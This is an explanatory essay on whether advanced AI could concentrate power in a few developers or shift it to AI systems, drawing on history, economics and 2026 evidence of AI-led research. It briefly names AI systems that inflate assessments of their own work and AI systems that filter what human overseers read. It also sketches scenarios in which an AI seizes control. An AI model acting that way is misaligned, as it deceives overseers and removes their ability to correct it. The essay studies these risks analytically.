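# Power Between AI Developers and Human Societies: Who Drives Innovation, and What Could Keep a Balance

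## What is the concentration-of-power argument?

The concentration-of-power argument is that advanced artificial intelligence could put a very small number of people in charge of most of what happens in a society, because they would no longer need everyone else. Governments now need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need staff. People whose work is needed can withhold it, which gives them some say in how things are run. If AI systems did the work instead, most people would lose that say, and whoever controlled the systems would gain it.

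*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon takes about 1.5 million to run. Anyone who wants to do something that large has to convince many people that it is worth doing, or at least tolerable. A small group with a workforce of AI systems could do it without having to convince so many people.

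### Terms

Writers on the subject often start from the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out "his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this for AI, defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against the resistance of others. Weber's wording suggests a person with a will, whereas an "actor" can also be a company, a state or software. The newer definition also clearly covers cases where nobody resists, perhaps because nobody noticed in time.

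Economic power comes from controlling what other people need to make a living or run a business, such as money, jobs or infrastructure. Political power is the ability to make and enforce a society's rules. Each can be turned into the other, as when a rich donor funds a campaign or a government awards a contract. Stead and Hobbs add military power and what they call epistemic power, meaning control over what people know and believe.

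Power is concentrated when a very small group holds most of it and others have few ways to check it. A check is any rule, institution or rival that can stop or reverse what a powerful actor does, such as a court or a competitor. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain power, that actor or group must use it to disempower most people severely, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that gets very rich from AI, for example, meets only the first condition.

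Innovation here means the whole path from a new idea, through testing, to its use in the economy or government. This broad definition matters because AI may speed up finding ideas long before it speeds up testing and using them.

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. During training, its developer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program performs well. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable models of its time; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are current examples. These companies usually sell access to their best models over the internet and keep the weights private. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of its control over who uses the model, but few organisations own the data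 centres needed to run it for millions of users.

### The argument in five steps

Each step below could turn out to be false, and each comes with the questions on which it depends.

1. AI systems take over a growing share of work and discovery, including research on AI itself. Earlier machines replaced one kind of labour at a time, as the spinning jenny replaced hand spinning. AI could replace many kinds at once. *How much innovation do AI systems and their makers already drive?*
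2. The people who control AI systems then need other people less, whether as workers, soldiers or officials. *Why would people lose bargaining power if machines do the work? What happens to human skill and judgement when machines do the inventing?*
3. Few organisations control the most capable AI. Building it costs a great deal, and a developer in the lead may be able to use its AI to build the next system faster than its rivals can. *Will the gains go to a few developers or be competed away? Could one company or government pull decisively ahead?*
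4. Existing checks on power work partly because the powerful need many people. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. A law against seizing power has force because the people who would have to carry out the seizure might obey the law instead. *What checks on developers exist, and who checks the checkers?*
5. Power therefore moves to those who control AI, and it may not move back, since people who have lost their leverage have little left with which to regain it. *Under what conditions could machine and human innovation stay in balance? Would spreading access or ownership keep power spread?*

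The argument still applies if control of AI is fairly widespread. Suppose fifty companies had equally good systems. Their owners would still need workers less than before, and so would the owners of businesses that used those systems. Power would move from people who live on wages to people who own capital, a group much larger than the heads of AI companies but much smaller than the whole population. The number of developers affects how small the group that gains power is.

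The argument also doesn't require machines to do everything, only enough that a general strike would be no more than an inconvenience. Forecasts of full automation are uncertain. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about whole occupations, the date was 2116. A gap of almost seventy years between such similar questions suggests that the wording strongly affected the answers, which also predate today's models.

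80,000 Hours acknowledges several ways the argument could fail. AI progress could level off. AI could speed up AI research only modestly, in which case trailing companies would catch up with the leader. Competition could make strong models available to everyone. If some tasks still required people, those tasks might hold back the whole economy and become very well paid. Voters, journalists and rival elites, who all stand to lose from extreme concentration, might see it coming and get laws passed to prevent it. Would-be autocrats might also hesitate to stage a takeover with machines that could turn on them. 80,000 Hours concludes that extreme concentration is likely enough to be very worrying but "far from guaranteed", which seems fair because the argument depends on so many steps.

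The claim that power "may not move back" has the least support. Stead and Hobbs argue for it by going through what has unseated rulers in the past. Heads of state have depended on generals and senior officials who could remove them, and company leaders have depended on boards and executives, but loyal AI systems could replace both groups. Rival countries have overtaken badly run ones, which would be harder against a self-reinforcing AI lead. Leaders also die and societies change their minds, while values built into an AI system might persist. This argument works by elimination, so it depends on the list being complete. A regime of this kind has never existed, so nobody knows what new weaknesses it would have, and a handful of people who share control of everything could still fall out.

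### Who would hold the power?

People discussing AI and power often conflate three outcomes: a few humans hold most power, AI systems hold most power, or one state holds power over all the others.

A power concentration puts power in few hands, while a power shift moves it from humans to AI systems. They can happen separately or together. A dictator with an obedient army of machines would concentrate power without shifting it, because a human would still decide. Power would shift without being concentrated if thousands of separate AI systems ran companies and ministries and dealt mainly with each other, while the humans nominally in charge approved what they could not follow. Power would then be as widely spread as it is today, but among different holders. A single AI system that seized control would both shift and concentrate power.

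Dominance by one state is a separate matter, because the dominant state could be a democracy with two hundred million voters or a dictatorship run by six people. Foreigners would have little say in either case, but the difference would matter greatly to the country's own citizens. Only the dictatorship would be a power concentration in the sense defined above.

Real events might mix all of these. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government merges the country's AI projects under a nine-member council, and Apex secures three of the seats. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated, leaving the US far more powerful than any other state. Executives of Apex and one other company steer the council through AI systems that draft the proposals, evaluate the options and filter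 what the other members read. It would be hard to say when the executives stopped using the systems and started depending on them. 80,000 Hours therefore treats human and AI power as a spectrum, and does not assume that either extreme is clearly worse.

The distinction still matters in practice, because a remedy for one outcome can do nothing to prevent another. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend, so that the systems don't take power for themselves. Complete success would not stop the dictator with the obedient army. It might even help the dictator, because human conscripts sometimes refuse orders, while a perfectly aligned AI soldier would obey unless its makers had trained it to refuse unlawful orders.

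### Where the argument came from

One of the earliest concepts came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), based on remarks first published in 2002, describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency, a "singleton", could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to arise eventually. One route was a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, which the leader could use to stop others from catching up.

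A singleton differs from concentrated power. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine, but also a democratic world republic and even a moral code that everyone follows because it is in their interest. Three dictators who divided the planet between them would be an extreme concentration of power but not a singleton. Bostrom also saw advantages in having a single agency at the top. It could end arms races, and if people set it up before anyone had a decisive technological lead, it could share the benefits more fairly than the winner of a race would. The drawback is that other states can invade a badly governed state, outcompete it or take in its emigrants, but nothing would exist outside a bad singleton to do the same. Bostrom added that good security technology might make such a singleton stable forever.

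In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw on a thousand years of history to argue that new technology made most people better off only where workers and citizens had enough power to claim a share. In the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, English mill owners grew rich while wages barely moved. This version of the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or a single winner. It also leaves more room for choice because, in Acemoglu and Johnson's view, people with power decide the direction a technology takes. Machines have also moved power towards new groups before. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the printing press, which helped shift power from the church to city merchants.

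In 2025 several papers made these concerns a research subject of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is about a slow, unplanned loss of human influence, and *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about deliberate seizures of power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine asked what happens to governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work for revenue. The field remains small. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on the problem. As of September 2025, it knew of one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

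### How concentrated is power now?

According to 80,000 Hours, no country currently earns more than a quarter of the world's gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what economies produce in a year, and no company earns as much as 1%.

The figure for countries is now slightly out of date. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses October forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), projects that the United States will produce $32.6 trillion in 2026, about 25.5% of a world total of just over $128 trillion. Those sums convert currencies at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, China has the largest economy. Statistics Times' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026) puts China $11.7 trillion ahead of the United States, which makes its output roughly $44 trillion. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix*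 (2026) projects a world total of $223 trillion on the same measure, so China's share is about a fifth. On either measure, no country is close to producing as much as the rest of the world combined.

The figure for companies is right, with room to spare. Amazon became the world's largest company by sales, with $717 billion in 2025, Meyersohn reported in *Amazon overtakes Walmart to lead the world in sales*. That equals 0.6% of world output that year, which the IMF puts at $118 trillion. Even this overstates Amazon's share, because sales include the cost of goods bought from other firms, which GDP excludes to avoid double counting. The largest companies also still need many people. The 500 in Fortune's *Global 500* (2026) employ 70.2 million, an average of about 140,000 each.

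Political power is less evenly spread. 80,000 Hours estimates that over two billion people live in electoral democracies and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections. Most people therefore have no free and fair vote for AI to weaken, and the need for their labour may account for more of the leverage they have.

Shares of GDP also don't show how few companies dominate key parts of the AI industry. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI.

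## How much innovation do AI systems and their makers already drive?

The argument's first step is that AI systems take over a growing share of work and discovery. By late 2026, this had happened with new ideas in mathematics and, to a lesser degree, with research on AI itself. Testing ideas in the physical world and putting them to use still depended mostly on people.

Industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026). This doesn't prove that a few firms dominate, because "industry" includes many companies besides the frontier developers, and the count doesn't measure how good each model is.

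### New ideas in mathematics

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to see who has the ideas. A proof needs no factory or clinical trial, and if someone writes it in the programming language Lean, a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), a language model first solved a fairly famous problem in May 2026, when OpenAI's model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations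 of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward.

People contributed very different amounts to these results. In August Anthropic staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. These zeros reveal how the prime numbers are spread out. Claude couldn't prove the conjecture, but it raised the share of zeros known to be on the line. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Claude worked for a day and a half, coordinated about 60 subordinate AI agents and produced 31 million tokens, or fragments of text. TechSpot reports that the human input was largely encouragement, such as telling the model to "believe in itself". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real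 idea", which the result seemed to supply.

OpenAI tried the same hands-off approach on a much larger scale. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts with solutions or partial progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product the company already sells.

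A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one paper contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. Other errors may turn up. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, so somebody has to check the rest by reading the arguments.

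The Riemann hypothesis itself needed a specialist. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that already appeared together in a simplified "toy" setting, and found the part of number theory where the same combination might work. From there Claude did more and more, and near the end, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me". For instance, to study the primes up to some size X, the argument chains together many copies of a construction called a theta lift. Claude proposed a chain √X links long, or a thousand links for primes up to a million.

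This account comes from Alpöge, a participant who works for the company that sells Claude, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) likewise judges that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. Competition also mattered. Alpöge's timeline of the discovery begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends less than six weeks later, so one company's published work contributed directly to another's.

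All of these results also rest on a great deal of earlier human mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Fields Medalist Tim Gowers made a similar observation about the unit distance result but thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself. That seems right, since human mathematicians also build on their predecessors' work and still get credit for their own theorems.

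Experts had not expected any of this so soon. Williams notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A panel of forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Any current list of the kinds of research AI can't do will probably need revising.

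Several of the models behind these discoveries were unavailable to outsiders at the time. An internal OpenAI model produced the October manuscripts and the Navier–Stokes solution, and an early version of Astra, then the company's next major model, produced ten other results in August. The Navier–Stokes solution cost millions of dollars in computing, but that was unusual. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding all ten August solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's rates for its Sol model. A university department could easily have paid that, but OpenAI wasn't selling the model. OpenAI has since released Astra, so this kind of head start can be short.

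### Research on AI itself

The share of AI research done by AI systems matters more for the concentration of power than their share of research in any other field, because it could help a leading company keep its lead.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the third quarter, they shipped more than 45 times as much, according to the filing.

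Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises Anthropic's August risk report. In the report, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The company doesn't say that its research sped up more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, and such an increase is hard to believe.

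AI can write nearly all the code for a research project without doubling the project's pace, because the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of a project and AI makes that part instant. Deciding what to try, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean still take the other 60% of the original time, so the project runs 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast as before.

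Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's part in research as a whole. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, the company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, sets out the method:

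1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its records for July, including messages on Slack, its workplace chat system.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much of it AI does.
4. A separate Claude model graded the answers on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

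AI "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. No task that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, but AI at least "collaborates", the level below leading, in over 90% of the work.

An outsider can learn more from the rise than from the level. A grader biased in Claude's favour would probably have been biased in February too, so bias alone can't easily explain a jump from under 1% to 26%. The 26% depends on judgement calls, such as how to distinguish collaborating from leading, and on records that may omit decisions people made in informal conversation. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, since a high number would impress investors but worry regulators. The company plans to let independent evaluators monitor figures like these, which would help.

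Leading a task is also different from deciding whether it is worth doing. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement by comparing its choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments taken from real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice matched the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

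Independent tests show fast progress as well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

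A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers can be checked. More fundamentally, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. Only the companies have that evidence, so for now everyone else depends on them for it.

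### Testing ideas

Computers have made testing almost as fast as discovery in mathematics. Anthropic notes that mathematicians can take months or years to become confident that a new result is correct, but checking the Riemann proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, took a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), written by the volunteers who maintain Lean's shared library of mathematics, reports that dozens of people ran the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written programs checked the reasoning.

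The mathematician Michael Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run another full set of checks on the proof, and published the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On the day that Alpöge released the proof, a Stanford mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same conjecture, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

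Most other sciences have nothing like Lean. A chemist has to make the compound, and a doctor has to wait to see whether patients recover. Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026). Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

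The scientists estimated their own time savings, which people can easily misjudge, and Google sells AI. The finding about backlogs is more persuasive because Google has little reason to exaggerate it. But it doesn't show whether the extra hypotheses are any good, since weak ones would lengthen the backlog too.

If the bottleneck has moved, laboratories, instruments and patients willing to join trials become more valuable. AI developers have few of these, so hospitals, universities and drug companies would keep some influence over innovation even if AI systems generated every new hypothesis.

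### Adoption, and the case that change will be slow

Ideas that pass their tests still have to enter ordinary work, and one way to judge how close AI is to doing that work is to test it on real tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

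Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, however, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work. This is another reason for caution about Anthropic's 26%, since Claude models did the grading. Epoch is a single organisation judging by its own standards, and an employer might accept slightly worse work at a fraction of the price. Even so, Epoch's test covers skills that benchmarks tend to omit, such as noticing which result matters.

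There is less evidence on how people use AI. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from early in the year and found that tasks from computing and mathematical jobs made up 35% of those on Claude.ai, its consumer website. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%. This drop overstates how fast use is broadening, because some programmers had moved to another Anthropic product. Adoption can be quick where individuals decide for themselves. For example, Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI.

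Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give the fullest version of the sceptical case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They doubt that better models will transform society as quickly as the models improve. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research.

One reason is what they call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Developers can train a model on a checkable task by having it make many attempts, scoring each one automatically and adjusting the model so that it succeeds more often. A program can score a proof this way, but it can't determine whether a school's new timetable is wise, and people may need a year to find out. Williams raises a similar doubt about the Riemann proof, and imagines a world in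 which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. If a hospital buys a program that reads scans better than its radiologists do, someone still has to decide who is responsible for a missed tumour, persuade the insurer, retrain the staff and work out what to do with patients whom the program flags but nobody has time to see. A more capable program would speed up little of this. On this view, what happened in mathematics in 2026 is a poor guide to the rest of the economy, because mathematicians could accept a proof without reorganising anything.

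Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, draws a very different lesson from the same proof. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. His argument fits much of AI research, where results can be scored by measures such as how fast a program runs or how many errors a model makes. But researchers also have to choose which experiments deserve a month of computing time, and no automatic test scores that choice.

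METR's results suggest that open-ended work may not be safe from AI even if the gap between it and checkable work widens. Models are improving on METR's hard-to-score tasks too, and the gap may be growing only because they are improving faster on checkable ones. The argument that organisations change slowly looks stronger, at least for hospitals and ministries. It is weakest for AI developers, who understand the tools, write their own rules for using them and have strong incentives to move quickly. By its own estimate, Anthropic went from under 1% to 26% in six months. If developers change fast while most other organisations change slowly, the developers' lead will grow.

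### Who chooses the questions?

Nobody has measured AI's share of all innovation. The evidence comes from one science whose results are unusually easy to check, one company's account of its own work, and a few tests and surveys. It supports the claim that AI companies now lead in producing certain kinds of ideas, but not the stronger claim that they control how ideas are put to use, because most of that process still takes place in other institutions.

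The companies have growing influence over which questions get answered and when the public learns the result. Alpöge wrote that the timing of the Riemann announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect". Torres reports that this had been a matter for discussion with Anthropic's leadership. Before OpenAI's October release, an independent group of mathematicians that advises the company had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish but kept testing.

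The companies also disagree about who deserves the credit. Google DeepMind still puts its researchers' names on its papers. Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs as a company. An OpenAI spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that one of its papers named no people because it was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which states that credit and responsibility should stay with humans.

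Buzzard suggested to Fortune (2026) that people might keep a place in mathematics by knowing what to ask. For now people mostly choose the problems, though those who put them to the strongest models are often company employees. But people may not keep this role. When Anthropic's staff asked Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in August, the result that impressed Maynard answered a different question, and Anthropic calls it an "unintended byproduct" of the request.

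## Why would people lose bargaining power if machines do the work?

People who do no paid work can still have political influence. Politicians in most democracies compete for the votes of pensioners, for example. So most people would not automatically lose their say in how society works if AI systems took over most jobs. The argument that they would lose it starts from the theory that powerful people made concessions in the past because refusing would have left them worse off than conceding.

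### Why elites extended the vote

In the nineteenth century, the wealthy men who governed Britain gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did so to avoid a revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced the first major reform in 1831, a year after widespread riots, and said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". That reform still left about 23 million people without a vote. More unrest preceded the reforms of 1867 and 1884, and the 1867 act made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% by 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds at school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

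Acemoglu and Robinson think that paying people to stay calm often failed as an alternative to sharing the vote, because nobody expected the payments to last. Their mathematical model has a rich elite and a poor majority. The poor can always win a revolution, but the fighting destroys part of the country's wealth. In quiet years the damage would be too great for revolution to be worth attempting, but in some years, perhaps after a lost war or during a slump, it would be smaller and the threat becomes real. The elite can then give the poor money or give them the vote, which would let the majority set taxes from then on.

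Suppose redistribution gives a poor family 10 a year and revolution is a real threat in one year out of five. With the vote, the family gets 10 every year. Without it, the family gets 10 this year, but the elite pays only under threat, so the family can expect an average of 2 a year after that. Let T be the yearly transfer, q the chance of a threat in any given year, and β the weight people give to next year compared with this one. The vote is worth T/(1 − β) to the family, while payments under threat are worth T + βqT/(1 − β). The difference, β(1 − q)T/(1 − β), is the value of the payments the elite would skip in years without a threat. If the difference is large enough, the poor prefer revolution to the payments, and the elite can prevent it only by giving them the vote.

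Oddly, a constant threat makes the vote less likely. If q is close to 1, the elite will have to keep paying, so people believe its promises and don't need the vote to enforce them. People can therefore have enough leverage to win an income without winning power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this argument to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a real democracy, while Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended the vote first.

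Historians have other explanations for the reforms. One is that Enlightenment ideas changed the elite's values, but those ideas had spread across Europe long before Germany and Sweden democratised. Another is that parties wanted the new voters' support. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 act, but it enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties, where the party was strong, and the Conservatives lost the next election. These replies are convincing about Britain, though four European countries are a small sample for a general law. Democracy also reduces inequality less reliably than the model implies. Acemoglu, Naidu, Robinson and colleagues later concluded that its effects on inequality are ambiguous.

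### What automation changes

A simple example with hypothetical numbers shows how machines could change the elite's decision. It includes repression, which Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves out.

In a hypothetical society, workers demand better pay and threaten a general strike. The elite would lose 60 units by sitting out the strike, 40 by breaking it by force, and 30 by meeting the demand, so it concedes. Once machines take over most of the work, the elite would lose only 10 by sitting out a strike, so it can ignore the demand.

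| Situation | Cost of a strike | Cost of repression | Cost of conceding | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work and the policing | 60 | 40 | 30 | Concede |
| Machines do most of the work | 10 | 40 | 30 | Ignore the demand |
| Machines do most of the policing | 60 | 20 | 30 | Repress |
| Machines do most of the work, and growth makes the concession cheap | 10 | 40 | 5 | Concede |

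The elite will concede anything that costs it less than its best alternative. At the start, workers could have won concessions that cost the elite almost 40. Automated work cuts that limit to 10 and automated policing cuts it to 20, so either change alone weakens the workers, though they can still win smaller concessions. In the last row, workers could still get what they demand because AI makes the elite so rich that the same demand costs it only 5. Conceding is then the cheapest choice again, even though the workers can do little harm.

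Automation makes strikes less damaging, but people who have lost their jobs can still revolt, and may have more reason to. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, inequality makes revolution more attractive because the poor have less to lose and more to seize. If repression remained as hard as it is now, mass unemployment might increase the pressure on the elite. Whether people would lose bargaining power therefore depends heavily on whether AI also makes repression easier.

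### Does AI make repression cheaper?

The most careful evidence comes from China, where *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched records of local unrest with 28,023 contracts that public security bodies had awarded to facial-recognition firms. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province bought a system to cover at least 30 million people.

When a prefecture (a unit of local government) had more unrest in one quarter, its security agencies bought more facial recognition technology in the next. Purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) for each standard deviation of extra unrest.

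Finding out whether the technology worked was harder. Police buy most of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the cameras caused protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which police can't control. Weather that tends to bring on unrest had less effect in prefectures that already had more facial recognition for public security. Systems that other public bodies had bought made no such difference, so the calmer prefectures were probably not just richer or more technically advanced.

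Agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This matters for bargaining power because a smaller force has fewer officers who might refuse an order. The contracts also helped the industry. Within two years of winning a contract that followed unrest, a firm was producing about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. Spending on repression can therefore help pay for innovation that makes later repression cheaper.

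The study by Beraja and colleagues is good evidence that AI has made everyday control easier, but much weaker evidence that a government could survive without the loyalty of its soldiers. The data come largely from the 2010s, and cameras that help police deal with local protests might do little against a national uprising or a mutiny. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

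### Owners without workers

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho takes the same reasoning to an extreme. He argues that the rich have always depended on other people's labour and skill. Even a feudal lord needed peasants, a clerk and a blacksmith, and custom gave him obligations to them in return. Industrialists needed healthy, educated workers, which gave them a reason to accept public schools and hospitals. Owners of sufficiently capable robots would need none of these people.

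Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays tax, and spends the profits on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners. With good enough robots, it could convert the factory to make more robots, which would farm the family's land and run the household. The family would hardly buy or sell anything, so the government would have little to tax. The family would also rarely meet anyone poorer. Carvalho expects this isolation to erode the shared identity and sympathy that might otherwise lead the rich to support democracy and a welfare state.

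Carvalho thinks this could happen whether or not a few companies dominate the AI market. But if robots were cheap enough for everyone, ordinary households could also use them to produce what they need, though they would lack the family's land, energy and raw materials. Ownership of these resources might then determine who prospered, and it was unequal long before AI.

Carvalho presents this future as a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome, and treats the rich as a single group with a single interest. Real elites compete with each other, and a losing faction may look for support among everyone else. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that such rivalry explains the British reforms, but it is still one way people with little economic leverage could win concessions.

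### Gradual disempowerment

In Carvalho's account, elites act in their own interest and keep control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that could happen without anyone wanting it and could eventually leave even the elites powerless.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, which has kept them tied to human needs even when nobody was steering. They think the second reason may matter more, though it is easy to miss because every society so far has needed people to function.

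Household spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most households can spend because someone in them earns money. If AI systems earned the money for their owners and also decided how to invest it, production would follow human wishes less closely. In culture, ideologies that ruined their followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep producing and spreading such ideas without human believers. In government, officials and police can refuse orders, and automating their work would remove that restraint. Leaders also need taxpayers to prosper, but revenue from AI would make them less dependent on taxpayers.

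Competition pushes firms and countries to hand decisions to machines. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear one that does not. People can lose bargaining power this way without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its user asked.

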